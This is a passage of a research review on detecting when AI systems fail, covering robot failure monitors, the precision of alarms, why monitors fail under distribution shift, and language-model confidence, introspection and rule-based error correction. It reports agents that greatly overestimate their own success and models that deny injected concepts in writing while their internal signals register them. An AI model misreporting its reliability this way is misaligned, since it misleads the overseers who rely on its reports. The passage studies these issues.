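*EgoOddball* (Li, Fan and colleagues, 2026) measured the size of this effect. It compared a clock that received no sensor data with FIPER, a 2025 detector that combines the unfamiliarity of the camera images and the spread of the actions a policy proposes. The table gives balanced accuracy, the average of the share of failures caught and the share of successes that raise no alarm. Chance is 0.5. The last column includes only attempts still running at a quarter of the maximum length, where a clock cannot do better than chance.

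| Task | FIPER | Clock | FIPER at a quarter of the maximum length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting | 0.661 | 0.726 | 0.547 |
| Stacking | 0.732 | 0.500 | 0.601 |
| PushT | 0.712 | 0.971 | 0.533 |
| Pretzel | 0.850 | 0.850 | 0.669 |
| PushChair | 0.969 | 1.000 | Too few attempts |

On PushT, FIPER caught 98% of failures but raised a false alarm in 56% of successful attempts, while the clock caught every failure and raised a false alarm in only 6%. FIPER did better on a measure that gives more credit for early alarms. The clock never significantly beat FIPER on that measure and was clearly worse on Stacking and Pretzel, so FIPER seems to extract some useful information from the robot.

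The effect also appears in *RESCUE* (Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues, 2026), where counting the steps in an attempt was enough to give a perfect AUROC of 1.0 in simulation. Another simple monitor's AUROC fell from 0.979 to 0.637 when it was limited to the early part of each attempt. SAFE controls for attempt length. Where success would have ended simulated attempts early, it cuts them to the shortest length for each task, and it runs all real attempts at a given task for the same time. This makes SAFE's lower scores easier to trust than a near-perfect score from a test without such a control.

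### Other sources of warning

A monitor trained on errors may miss kinds of failure that were absent from its training set. Several other methods need few or no labelled failures, but they also miss some kinds of failure.

Disagreement between models is one cue that a model has made an error. If several pedestrian detectors process the same image and give different answers, at least one must be wrong. But disagreement can't reveal an error that all the detectors share. Suppose five detectors each miss 10% of pedestrians. If their misses were independent, all five would miss the same person only once in 100,000 cases. But if none of their training sets contained people wearing reflective strips, all five might miss such a person every time, and their agreement would look like good evidence that the road was empty.

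A version that needs less compute takes several samples from one model and measures how much they vary. SAFE reports that, on the hardware it used, generating ten possible actions instead of one still made one robot model 1.5 times slower and another 2.2 times slower. Samples from a single model also share all its training, so they can contain the same mistake even more easily than outputs from separate models can.

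Other methods estimate a model's uncertainty without a separate error predictor. *Coherent Moment Propagation* (2026) does this for pre-trained robot policies. On nine simulated tasks with success rates between 30% and 70%, its alarms had an accuracy of 0.794 and came, on average, 47% of the way through an attempt's maximum length. It needed only 20 attempts per task to set its threshold.

Out-of-distribution detectors measure how far an input is from the training data. Many use the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far a set of activations lies from the training average, relative to the usual spread in each direction. A large distance means the input is unusual, but the robot may still handle it well. These detectors can also miss failures, because a familiar input can still be difficult. SAFE adapted two learned detectors of unfamiliar activations to its real-robot tasks, and on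 new tasks their AUROCs were only 0.46 and 0.52.

*VLA-FAIL* (Seligmann, Gospodinov and colleagues, 2026) combines the Mahalanobis distance with a check on the robot's plans. A policy typically plans a series of movements, carries out the first few and then plans again. If the new plan repeatedly conflicts with the unused part of the old one, something is probably wrong. Either check can raise an alarm on its own, and the system needs no examples of failure.

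On a real task with blocks, the combination caught 52% of one model's failures with no false alarms, compared with 7% for the distance alone and 47% for the check on plans alone. It raised the time per decision from 136 to 139 milliseconds. The detection rate depends heavily on the threshold, which the researchers set from only 20 successful attempts. They warn that a single unusual attempt in that set can raise the threshold enough that many failures go undetected.

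Seligmann and colleagues also identify failures that neither check is likely to catch, such as a robot that confidently stops or ignores its instruction. Its movements may be smooth and its activations ordinary while it does the wrong thing. Errors of this general type may not be rare. *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing* reports that 13.6% of a robot model's failures in one simulated benchmark involved the wrong target, though none did in the real-robot data.

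Hyperdimensional computing is another way to build the second model. It uses very long vectors that a program can combine by simple arithmetic and compare by similarity. Shakarian describes frameworks that use this representation for auxiliary models of residual errors, the part of the answer that the main model gets wrong. The survey gives no detection rates for these frameworks, so they are hard to compare with the robot monitors. The representation also does not solve the problem of labels, because a main model that fits its training data closely leaves little residual error in that data to learn from.

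### Why most alarms can be false

A monitor can have a high detection rate and a low false-alarm rate and still be wrong most of the time it raises an alarm. Suppose the pedestrian detector fails on 1% of images, and its monitor catches 90% of those failures with a false-alarm rate of 5%. Out of 10,000 images:

- The detector fails on 100, and the monitor catches 90 of these failures.
- The detector is right on the other 9,900, and the monitor raises a false alarm on 495 of them.
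- Only 90 of the 585 alarms are real, or about 15%.

In general, if p is the share of inputs on which the base model fails, r is the monitor's recall and f is its false-alarm rate, the monitor's precision is

pr / (pr + (1 − p)f).

When failures are rare, the false-alarm rate matters much more than recall. Catching all 100 failures would raise precision only to 17%. For half the alarms to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 5% to about 0.9%. Even with 99% recall and a false-alarm rate of 3%, only a quarter of a monitor's alarms would be real.

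Laboratory tests tend to hide this because they contain so many failures. Half of SAFE's real-robot attempts failed, and at that rate the monitor in the example would have a precision of 95%. AUROC and balanced accuracy do not depend on how common failures are, so neither shows how much precision will fall in ordinary use.

A false alarm rate that is low per image can still produce frequent false alarms. At a rate of 5% per image, a camera that produces 30 images a second would trigger about 1.5 false alarms a second. MIND reduces brief false alarms by requiring a high score for several consecutive images. This helps less when the cause lasts, since a harmless reflection that confuses the monitor in one image will probably still be there in the next.

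More frequent failures do not necessarily make alarms worth acting on. In one of Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues' simulations, 14% of attempts failed. A monitor that checked whether the arm was still making progress caught 88% of the failures with a 7% false alarm rate, so about two thirds of its alarms were real. Yet resetting the robot after every alarm was worse than ignoring them all. With the same detection rate and timing, resetting would have been worthwhile only if the false alarm rate was no more than 1%. Even for a detector that caught every failure immediately, the limit was only 2.0% to 3.3% across the two main tests, because each unnecessary reset wasted an attempt that would have succeeded. These limits depend on how bad failures and resets are assumed to be, and a reset would be more worthwhile if failures broke things.

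### The monitor can fail too

The most basic objection to this approach is that the monitor is itself a learned model, so a change in conditions that makes the base model worse may also make the monitor worse. Suppose that at night the pedestrian detector's failures rise from 1% to 20% of images, while the share the monitor catches falls from 90% to 50%. Undetected failures then rise from 0.1% to 10% of images, a hundredfold increase. Any further learned model added to watch the monitor would have the same problem.

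Tests on new tasks support the objection. Besides the fall in SAFE's AUROC on real robots, false alarms exceeded the chosen rate on three of its five benchmarks. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues set the threshold of a similar monitor to give 5% false alarms, but the rate on held-out tasks was 26.5%.

One reply, from Daftry and colleagues, is that a monitor may be able to detect an ambiguous image even when the vision system cannot recover the right answer from it. An overexposed photograph, for example, is easy to recognise but may not contain enough information to estimate depth. The monitor therefore need not be better than the base model at the original task, but recognising difficult inputs does not help with errors on inputs that look ordinary.

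Simpler monitors are another option. SAFE limits how closely its networks can fit peculiarities of the training tasks by giving them only one or two layers and penalising large weights during training. The results on real robots suggest that simplicity alone is not enough.

Monitors can also use different sensors. *IVOA* (2019), a paper on obstacle avoidance, describes earlier work that compared the objects detected by a robot's left and right cameras and treated discrepancies as signs of failure. But two ordinary cameras will both struggle on a dark road, so a thermal camera would be a more independent check for a car. It would also struggle in some conditions, such as hot days when people are about as warm as their surroundings, but those are less likely to coincide with darkness.

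Training the monitor on roads and weather missing from the detector's data could help in the same way. Engineers could also use those images to improve the detector itself. Both may be worth doing, since it could take fewer examples to learn that a detector is unreliable in fog than to make it reliable there. The monitor would still be untested in conditions that neither dataset contained.

Another reply is to accept that the monitor will sometimes be wrong and limit what its mistakes can do. Rao and Advani (2026), in *AI Training Manager*, use a language model to supervise other models' training by adjusting settings such as the learning rate. Each setting has a fixed range and a maximum change per decision, and an ordinary program rejects any proposal outside those limits. A car could similarly let its monitor reduce speed gradually but not brake hard. Rao and Advani do not present their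 limits as a formal safety guarantee. In the car, such limits would reduce the harm from a false alarm but would not help when the monitor misses a failure.

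## What language models can report about their own reliability

A language model can serve as its own monitor, without anyone building a second model, because a user can ask it for an answer and then ask how likely that answer is to be right. But language models learn from text in which people express confidence and doubt, so a model can produce a believable "I'm 90% sure" whether or not the number depends on the computation that produced the answer.

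### Four signals of confidence

Suppose someone asks a model for the capital of Australia, and it wrongly answers "Sydney". There are four common ways to estimate how reliable the answer is.

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and computes a probability for every token that could come next. If a model is asked for the capital of Australia and answers "Sydney", having given it a probability of 0.60 and "Canberra" 0.35, then 0.60 can serve as a confidence score. For longer answers, developers add up the logarithms of the token probabilities, or average the entropy, which measures how widely the probability is spread over possible next tokens. This takes very little extra computation, but a long answer can have a low probability just because there are many ways to word it.

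Sampling agreement is the share of repeated answers that match. If the model answers the question 20 times and 13 of the answers are "Sydney", agreement is 65%. Measuring agreement requires grouping answers that mean the same thing, and generating 20 answers takes about 20 times as much compute as generating one. Every sample may also contain the same mistake, as with the robot policies described earlier.

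Stated confidence is the number or phrase a model gives when asked how confident it is. This method works with any model, but the result depends on how the question is asked. *The Metacognitive Monitoring Battery* (Cacioli, 2026) cites work by Dai in which changing the scale from 0–100 to 0–20 substantially affected how well stated confidence separated right answers from wrong ones, because models tend to give round numbers.

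Probes are small classifiers trained on a model's internal activations. In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) record the activations at the last token of a question, in every fifth layer, and label each question by whether the model went on to answer it correctly. They fit a logistic regression, which multiplies each activation by a learned weight and converts the sum into a probability that the model will answer correctly. The probe gives this estimate before the model starts its answer. Like the monitors in the previous section, it requires access to the model's internals and a set of labelled answers.

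A model's stated confidence can conflict with how consistently it answers. When asked for the capital of Australia, a model might state 95% confidence in "Sydney" but give that answer in only 65% of samples. Researchers call stated confidence faithful if it matches the model's internal uncertainty, which they usually estimate from agreement between samples. Calibration instead compares confidence with correctness. If a model answered "Sydney" in 20 out of 20 samples and stated 100% confidence, its confidence would be faithful by this estimate even though the answer is wrong.

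### Separating self-monitoring from skill

Neither calibration error nor AUROC, the measures used so far, accounts for how good the model is at the task. This matters for AUROC because a system with better evidence about the answer usually has better evidence about its mistakes. Psychologists use signal detection theory to separate the ability to do a task from the ability to recognize one's own mistakes, and it can be applied to a model that judges whether claims are true or false.

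The theory assumes that each claim produces a certain amount of evidence, which is higher on average for true claims and varies around each average in a bell curve. The system answers "true" when the evidence exceeds a cut-off. Task ability, d′, is the distance between the two averages in standard deviations:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

H is the share of true claims that the system calls true, F is the share of false claims that it calls true, and z converts a proportion into a position on the bell curve. If H is 84% and F is 16%, then z(H) is about 1 and z(F) is about −1, so d′, which is z(H) − z(F), is about 2.

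An ideal system would base its confidence on the same evidence, and be more confident the further the evidence was from the cut-off. The theory then predicts how often the system would be highly confident when right and when wrong. If d′ is 2 and high confidence requires evidence at least one standard deviation from the cut-off, the system would be highly confident in 59% of its right answers and 14% of its wrong ones.

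Meta-d′ comes from running this calculation backwards. It is the d′ that an ideal system would need to produce the confidence ratings actually observed. Dividing it by the real d′ gives the M-ratio, which is 1 if confidence uses all the evidence behind the answers and lower if some of it is lost. Three invented models show the difference:

| Model | Accuracy | d′ | Highly confident when right | Highly confident when wrong | AUROC | Meta-d′ | M-ratio |
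|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 84% | 2.0 | 59% | 14% | 0.73 | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| B | 84% | 2.0 | 59% | 36% | 0.62 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| C | 69% | 1.0 | 59% | 36% | 0.62 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

B and C have the same AUROC for different reasons. C's confidence is as informative as its limited knowledge of the subject allows, so C probably needs to get better at the task. B has enough evidence to match A, so it could make its confidence more informative without learning any new facts.

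The survey by Liu and colleagues describes several limits of this method. It needs constrained formats, such as true-or-false questions, so it is hard to apply to an essay or a computer program. The result also depends on how researchers obtain the confidence ratings. An M-ratio can exceed 1 if the confidence rating reflects information that did not affect the answer. With these reservations, the survey rates the metacognitive sensitivity and efficiency of language models as generally weak to moderate.

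Someone choosing a model to deploy on a task may care more about AUROC than about the M-ratio, since AUROC describes how well the model's warnings will work on that task. The M-ratio is more useful for finding out what to fix.

### Keeping or withdrawing an answer

These measures don't cover whether a model acts on its uncertainty. Cacioli tests this with 524 questions in six areas, including learning made-up words, working out what people in a story believe and comparing numbers. In five of the areas, the model chooses after each answer whether to keep or withdraw it, and whether to bet on it. The main score is the withdrawal rate for wrong answers minus the rate for right ones. A model that withdraws 40% of its wrong answers and 5% of its right ones therefore scores 35 points.

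The 20 models behaved very differently from one another. Five, including four versions of Google's Gemini, kept at least 95% of their answers, whether right or wrong. DeepSeek R1 withdrew 91–99% of its answers even though nearly all of them were correct. Eight models averaged more than 15 points, led by Claude Sonnet 4.6 with 39.4. Model size had no consistent effect. On the questions about calibration, larger versions of GPT-5.4 scored higher than smaller ones, larger Qwen models scored lower, and Gemma models of different sizes scored about the same.

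Cacioli's data suggest that a model's accuracy is a poor guide to how well it picks out its own errors. The correlation between accuracy and the withdrawal score was 0.16. Cacioli describes the rankings for accuracy and self-monitoring as "largely inverted", but an inversion would produce a strongly negative correlation. Some models do fit that description, such as GLM-5, which came first in accuracy and ninth in self-monitoring, and Claude Haiku 4.5, which came 13th and second. Cacioli also mentions a study of four smaller models on 224,000 factual trials, in which the rankings were exactly reversed. With four models, an exact reversal would occur by chance one time in 24.

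The individual scores are uncertain too. Each model was given each question only once, and its score could vary widely between areas (Sonnet's ranged from 8 to 93 points). A tendency to keep or withdraw answers may also partly reflect style.

In the sixth area, models chose whether to answer directly for full credit, take a hint for half credit or decline for a quarter. Sonnet answered 98.6% of these questions directly, which Cacioli interprets as monitoring without regulation. However, a hint is worth taking only if the chance of answering correctly without it is below a half. Sonnet scored 0.91 on this part, so answering without a hint was mostly sensible.

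### Forecasting success at a task

In 2022, Kadavath and colleagues tested whether language models could estimate their probability of answering a question correctly, which the researchers called P(IK), for "probability that I know". In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) tested the same ability in agents, which work through a task in many steps using tools. They used 100 programming tasks that required changing real software, on average 107 lines across four files. One copy of a model attempted each task and another estimated the chance of success, either from the task description and existing code or after seeing the finished changes.

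| Model | Actual success rate | Average estimate afterwards | AUROC before | AUROC afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Codex | 35% | 73% | 0.62 | 0.58 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 77% | 0.53 | 0.51 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 61% | 0.64 | 0.55 |

All three models were far too optimistic, and seeing the finished work did not help. If anything, their estimates became less informative, though with only 100 tasks the differences are not statistically significant. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that plausible-looking code distracts the model from how hard the task was. In one case, a model gave a 45% chance of success beforehand because it was unsure of the exact name of a setting the change depended on. After reading the code, it raised the estimate to 82%, but the code was wrong.

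Estimates made during the work were no more useful. Opus's average confidence was 58% a quarter of the way through and 17% at three quarters. But it fell slightly more on tasks that succeeded than on those that failed, so stopping runs when confidence dropped would have ended some that would have succeeded.

The overconfidence is easier to fix than the weak separation. Telling the assessing model to look for bugs reduced GPT's calibration error from 0.42 to 0.30, mainly by lowering all its estimates equally. A standard formula fitted to past outcomes reduced the error to 0.01, but the AUROC would still be 0.58, too low to help much in deciding which tasks to hand to a person.

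Better calibration can still improve decisions. Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, offered models nine programming contracts in sequence, each paying $1 for success and costing $1 for failure, with tasks chosen so that each model could solve half of them. Claude Sonnet 3.5 began by accepting too many contracts, but after several failures it accepted about half, and its profits rose. Its AUROC did not improve, so it had become more cautious without getting better at choosing which contracts to accept. GPT-4.1 hardly changed its estimates and roughly broke even. The models' decisions were approximately rational given their own estimates of success, so the main problem was overestimation.

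Barkan and colleagues also asked ten models for a new estimate after every step of longer programming tasks. Only four separated successes from failures significantly better after finishing than after the first step. Models with extended reasoning did no better than the others.

There is less evidence about the newest models. *AgentTime* (2026) asked GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1 to forecast how long they would take on 222 tasks, which is a different skill from forecasting success. The models were too pessimistic, with 63% to 83% of forecasts too high. Each model's median forecast was 15 minutes, but their actual medians were 6, 10 and 13 minutes, so the forecasts seem to reflect little about each model's own speed.

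### Inside information or a sense of difficulty

Researchers disagree about why a model's confidence sometimes separates its right answers from its wrong ones. The model might have privileged access, meaning information about its internal state that an outside observer lacks. Or it might recognise the kinds of question that are hard for language models in general, in which case a different model could make the same predictions. Either could produce useful warnings, but recognising generally hard questions gives no reason to prefer self-assessment to an external assessor, a separate model that predicts the base model's results.

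In 2024, Binder and colleagues devised the standard test of whether a model has privileged access to itself. They trained one model to predict its own behaviour and a second model to predict the first model's behaviour from the same data. Because the data were the same, any advantage for the first model should come from access to itself. The first model did predict its own behaviour better, but Ashuach and colleagues note that the advantage was often limited to simple settings. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel add in *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) that the model may have been simulating its response to the situation it was asked about. That would count as privileged access, but it doesn't require the model to represent its own states.

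Most later comparisons have found no such advantage:

- *Would this change your answer?* (2026) trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B on claims about how each would respond if a prompt were different. The model trained on the other's behaviour predicted it just as well.
- *Generalized Correctness Models* (2025) found that Qwen2.5-72B and Llama3-70B were about equally good at predicting whether either would answer an exam question correctly. When the predictor could also see the answer, Qwen judged Llama's better than Llama did.
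- *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (2025) asked models to judge their own sampling temperature, a setting that controls how random their word choices are. They did no better than chance, or than other models judging the same text.
- *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) compared models' answers to questions about language with the probabilities that they and other models assigned to text. A model's answers matched its own probabilities no better than its similarity to the other models would predict.

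*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) reports an exception. A model's explanation of its answer helped others predict its behaviour more than an explanation by a different model that had given the same answer. Some of this advantage may come from a model's access to its own written reasoning, but the Gemma 3 models, which do not write such reasoning, also showed the advantage.

Singh and colleagues also re-examine tests in which researchers sort sentences into two groups according to a model's activations, then ask the model to predict the group for new sentences. Models had scored above chance, which seemed to show that they could monitor their activations. But simple classifiers given only the words, before the model had processed them, did as well or better. When the groups were unrelated to the sentences' meaning, the model did little better than always guessing the more common group.

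Comparisons between models can also miss privileged access. Ashuach and colleagues found that any two of Qwen-2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B were both right or both wrong on about 80% of factual questions and 75% of maths questions. A probe that reads Gemma's activations can therefore predict Llama's results quite well by detecting whether Gemma will succeed, even if Llama's activations contain information that Gemma's lack.

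To tell the two explanations apart, Ashuach and colleagues trained their probes on all the questions but tested them only on those where exactly one of the two models was right. A general sense of difficulty helps little on these questions, because each is easy for one model and hard for the other. On facts, probes that read a model's own activations did about 5% better than the best outside probe, with an advantage in all nine combinations of model and dataset. They had no advantage on maths.

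This makes sense if a model's success on a factual question depends partly on whether it can retrieve that fact, while the difficulty of a maths problem is more visible in the problem itself. The advantage also grew in the later layers, as it would if the signal came from retrieval. But the 5% probably overstates the benefit in ordinary use. The test puts outside probes at a disadvantage, because what they have learned about the other model's success now leads them to the wrong prediction. On the full set of questions, the advantage mostly disappeared. A probe can also find information that the model does not use when it states its confidence, so the result does not show that asking the model would work equally well.

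### Detecting an injected concept

Another approach is to change a model's internal state and ask whether it detects the change. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026; first released in 2025) does this with Anthropic's Claude models, using a method called concept injection. Lindsey records a model's activations when someone asks it about a word such as "dust", then subtracts its average activations for other words to get a vector that represents the concept. Lindsey then tells the model that researchers may inject thoughts into it, adds the vector to its activations in some trials, and asks whether it detects anything.

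A trial succeeded only if the model identified the concept and reported an injection before mentioning the concept. Otherwise, a model that had already written about dust could infer the injection from its own text. With the best layer and injection strength, Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20% of trials and raised no false alarms in 100 trials without an injection. The injections did not make it more likely to answer "yes" to unrelated questions, so a general tendency to agree does not explain its reports. Stronger injections often made the model talk incoherently about the concept instead of reporting the injection.

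Lindsey also planted an odd word, such as "bread", in the model's previous reply. When asked about it, the model usually called the word an accident. But if Lindsey had also injected the concept of bread into the activations before the reply, the model accepted the word as intentional. This suggests that the model was checking its earlier activations as well as the text.

Other groups have since found similar effects in models with public weights. *Latent Introspection* (2026) found that such models usually denied an injection in their written answers, even though the probabilities of possible answers showed that one had occurred. Written reports may therefore leave out information that a model's internal signals contain. According to *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), Rivera and Africa used a small amount of extra training to reach a detection rate of 95.5% with no false alarms,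 and a rate of 71.2% for identifying concepts absent from the training.

Singh and colleagues accept that detecting an injection requires privileged access, because the injection is in the activations and not in the prompt, but they dispute what the model detects. In Lindsey's trials, the model's state was unusual exactly when an injection was present, so a general sensitivity to anything unusual would produce the same reports. Singh and colleagues added trials with no injection, in which the prompt told the model that it was obsessed with a concept. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-3-32B, which had reproduced Lindsey's result, often reported these as injections too. When given "the prompt was manipulated" as a third option, neither model could reliably distinguish injections from manipulated prompts.

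Singh and colleagues could not run this test on the Claude models that Lindsey used, and they do not claim that their results rule out introspection. A general alarm for unusual internal states could still help predict failure, even if it cannot identify the cause. But these experiments did not test whether a model that detects injected concepts is better at detecting its own wrong answers, and most wrong answers may involve nothing as unusual as an injection.

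### Training better self-assessment

Post-training, in which developers turn a model that predicts text into an assistant, can both help and harm self-assessment. None of the models that Lindsey tested before post-training detected injections more often than they raised false alarms. But Liu and colleagues' survey cites evidence that training on human ratings can distort a model's internal uncertainty. It also cites research in which long written reasoning improved answers but made the model's assessment of them less accurate. The way developers measure progress may contribute to the problem. Cacioli points out that a test that scores only accuracy does not penalize a model for standing by every answer.

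Developers can also train self-assessment directly. Liu, Caciularu and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs*, train models to state confidence that matches their sampling agreement. The model writes several responses to a question, with a confidence for each sentence, and earns more reward when these numbers match how consistently it gives the same information. It also predicts what share of its confidence scores will match. If the prediction is P and the true share is T, the accuracy of this self-judgement is

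Z = 1 − (P − T)²

When a response is more faithful than average, the method multiplies the faithfulness part of the learning signal by 1 + Z, where Z is 1 for an exact prediction and lower for a less accurate one. For example, if 80% of the scores match, a prediction of 80% doubles that part of the signal, while a prediction of 30% multiplies it by 1.75. The model therefore learns most from responses that are both faithful and accurately judged. Other rewards, for correctness and ordinary calibration, discourage it from becoming more faithful by giving worse answers.

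Training on 2,000 questions from one dataset raised Qwen3-8B's average faithfulness score on ten datasets from 0.54 to 0.83, where 1 is perfect. The same training without the self-judgement step left the score at 0.51, so that step accounts for the paper's headline improvement of 63%. The step helped Llama-3.1-8B much less, raising its score from 0.77 to 0.84. Both trained models scored higher than GPT-5 (0.61) and Gemini 3.1 Pro (0.70). But faithfulness does not make the underlying uncertainty better at predicting errors. The gap between Llama's sampling agreement and its correctness was smaller without the self-judgement step (0.20) than with it (0.26).

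Training can instead compare confidence with what actually happens. Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, has an agent state at every step its confidence c that it will eventually complete the task. The reward is 1 − (c − Y)², where Y is 1 for success and 0 for failure. If the true chance of success is p, the expected reward is

1 − p(1 − p) − (c − p)²

which is highest when c equals p. An agent with a 30% chance of success expects a reward of 0.79 for stating 30% and only 0.43 for stating 90%, so it gains nothing by exaggerating.

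Hathidara trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on recordings of household tasks, text adventures and online shopping. The AUROC of its stated confidence, which measures how well confidence separates successes from failures, rose from 0.46–0.58 to 0.68–0.85. Before training, token entropy predicted success better than stated confidence in all three settings. Afterwards it did worse, and in at least two settings it fell below chance, because the model had become most certain of its wording on steps that led to failure. Developers who rely on token probabilities may need to check them again after any further training.

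Much of the improvement could have come from two simpler cues, the step number and the length of the output. A predictor given only these cues had an AUROC of 0.79 to 0.86, higher than the trained confidence in two of the three settings. Similarly, in the previous section, a clock matched a robot failure detector. After removing the effect of both cues, the trained confidence still had an AUROC of 0.63 to 0.81, compared with roughly chance before training.

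In a further experiment, the agent learned from its own live attempts at household tasks. Its calibration error fell from 0.42 to below 0.12, and AUROC over the first three steps rose by between 0.05 and 0.10, compared with a rise of 0.02 for training that rewarded only the correct output format. Because the agent attempted each task several times, Hathidara could also separate hard tasks from attempts that were going badly. From the first step, the trained agent could predict which tasks it was likely to fail. It was much less able to distinguish successful from failed attempts at the same task, where information about its own progress would have helped most.

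## Rules that detect and correct errors

Most of the monitors described so far produce a score but no reason that an engineer could check. Another way to predict a model's mistakes is to learn explicit rules about when it makes them. For the pedestrian detector, a rule might be "if the detector reports an empty road and the light reading is below a certain level, withdraw the report". An engineer can test such a rule on past drives and delete it if it does more harm than good.

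*Rule-Based Error Detection and Correction to Operationalize Movement Trajectory Classification* (Xi, Scaria and colleagues, 2023) introduced the approach for models that identify from GPS tracks whether someone is walking, cycling, driving or taking a bus or train. Later papers applied it to images, prices and the output of language models.

### Conditions, detection and correction

*Probabilistic Foundations for Metacognition via Hybrid-AI* (Shakarian, Simari and Bastian, 2025) explains the rules using a model that labels cars. The model can give a car more than one of the labels Ford, Toyota, Dodge, US and Japan, so a correct output for a Dodge is "Dodge, US".

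A condition is a true-or-false statement that may go with errors. It can concern the surroundings, the sensor, the model's own output or the output of another model. In the example, the condition is that the model has output the label US. A detection rule combines the condition with a predicted class:

error_Toyota(X) ← pred_Toyota(X) ∧ cond_US(X)

The arrow means "if" and ∧ means "and". When the model labels car X both Toyota and US, the rule withdraws the label Toyota. A rule can list several conditions, and any one of them triggers it.

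A correction rule assigns a new label:

corr_Dodge(X) ← cond_US(X) ∧ pred_Toyota(X)

In Xi and colleagues' system, the detection rules run first, and a correction rule can relabel only items that have lost a label. Neither kind of rule has to be right every time. For example, some cars labelled "Toyota, US" are Toyotas, and only the label US is wrong.

### What a detection rule does to precision

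Precision here is the share of the model's Toyota labels that are right, and recall is the share of real Toyotas that get the label. Let P be the precision before the rule, s the share of Toyota labels that meet the condition, and e the share of those labels that are wrong. Shakarian and colleagues prove an identity that, in this notation, gives the change in precision as

s / (1 − s) × (e − (1 − P))

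Suppose the model labels 1,000 cars as Toyotas and 800 of the labels are right. The condition is true for 100 of the 1,000, and 60 of those 100 labels are wrong. Then P is 0.80, s is 0.10 and e is 0.60, so removing those 100 labels raises precision by 0.10/0.90 × (0.60 − 0.20), or 0.044. Counting gives the same result, since 760 of the 900 remaining labels are right, a precision of 0.844.

The rule also removes 40 correct labels. If the data contains 1,000 real Toyotas, recall falls from 0.80 to 0.76. A detection rule can never raise recall, because it only removes labels.

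Shakarian and colleagues also prove that "error detection is necessary and sufficient" for precision not to fall. This result adds little to their definition, which calls a condition error detecting if the labels that meet it are right no more often than the class's labels overall. The overall precision is a weighted average of the precision of labels that meet the condition and of those that don't, so if one is below the average, the other must be above it.

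A condition can also meet the definition while barely improving precision. If only 21 of the 100 flagged labels were wrong, the condition would still qualify, but precision would rise only from 0.800 to 0.801, and 79 right labels would be lost.

The identity is more useful for thinking about distribution shift. A condition helps only while its error rate, e, is above the model's ordinary error rate for the class, 1 − P. Suppose the model meets unfamiliar cars and 70% of its Toyota labels are wrong, while 60% of the labels the condition flags are still wrong. Withdrawing the flagged labels would now lower precision, because they are correct more often than the rest. Shakarian and colleagues suggest that contradictions between labels should remain reliable under shift, since a car cannot be both a Toyota and an American make, even when the data change.

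### How a program learns the rules

People propose candidate conditions, and an algorithm chooses among them using labelled examples. In Xi and colleagues' method, engineers set a limit, ε, on how much recall a rule may cost. With 1,000 real Toyotas and ε at 0.05, a rule may withdraw at most 50 right labels. Three invented candidates show how the choice works:

| Condition | Wrong labels flagged | Right labels flagged |
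|---|---|---|
| The model also outputs US | 60 | 40 |
| Another model gives a different make | 90 | 70 |
| The picture is blurred | 20 | 8 |

The algorithm discards the disagreement condition, which would withdraw 70 right labels. It then repeatedly adds the condition that catches the most further errors within the limit, first the US label and then blur. If these two conditions flag different cars, the finished rule withdraws 80 wrong labels and 48 right ones, and precision rises to 0.862. A higher ε would admit more conditions, which usually raises precision and lowers recall.

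Kricheli, Vo and colleagues (2024), in *Error Detection and Constraint Recovery in Hierarchical Multi-Label Classification without Prior Knowledge*, point out that this procedure optimises the precision of the class and not the detection of errors. Their version maximises the F1 score of the warnings, which combines the warnings' own precision and recall:

F1 = 2 × errors flagged / (all labels flagged + all errors)

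The example has 200 wrong Toyota labels, so the disagreement condition has an F1 of 2 × 90 / (160 + 200), or 0.50. The other two conditions together have an F1 of 0.49. Xi and colleagues' algorithm discards the disagreement condition, which has a slightly higher F1 than the pair it keeps.

To find correction rules, Xi and colleagues' algorithm examines pairs of a condition and a predicted class, such as "US" and "Toyota". It calculates how often the proposed new label would be right and drops the pair if that rate is no higher than the model's existing precision for the new class.

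### Why relabelling is harder

A system can withdraw a label if it has evidence that the label is wrong, but to replace the label it also needs evidence of which one is right. Suppose the car model labels 500 other cars as Dodges, and 350 of those labels are right, a precision of 0.70. A correction rule then relabels the 100 flagged Toyotas as Dodges.

Shakarian and colleagues prove a limit on what this can achieve. If the share of real Dodges among the relabelled cars is no higher than the model's precision for Dodge, relabelling cannot raise that precision. The effect on the number of right answers is a separate matter:

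| Real Dodges among the 100 | Right labels before | Right labels after | Precision for Dodge afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35 | 40 | 35 | 385/600 = 0.642 |
| 45 | 40 | 45 | 395/600 = 0.658 |

Precision for Dodge falls in both cases, as the theorem predicts, but with 45 real Dodges the model gets five more answers right. The theorem covers the precision of one class, not overall accuracy. Accuracy improves whenever the new label is right more often than the old one among the flagged items, which here requires more than 40 real Dodges. Xi and colleagues' algorithm would reject both relabellings because 35% and 45% are below 70%, so it would miss the five extra right answers.

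Shakarian cites the theorem to show that even a very accurate cue may not lead to a correction that improves overall accuracy. The case of 35 Dodges shows that this can happen, but the claim needs a different argument, which Shakarian and colleagues give informally. A well-trained model already picks the most likely class, so if the condition adds no information about the right answer, the next most likely class will be right even less often than the one the rule withdrew.

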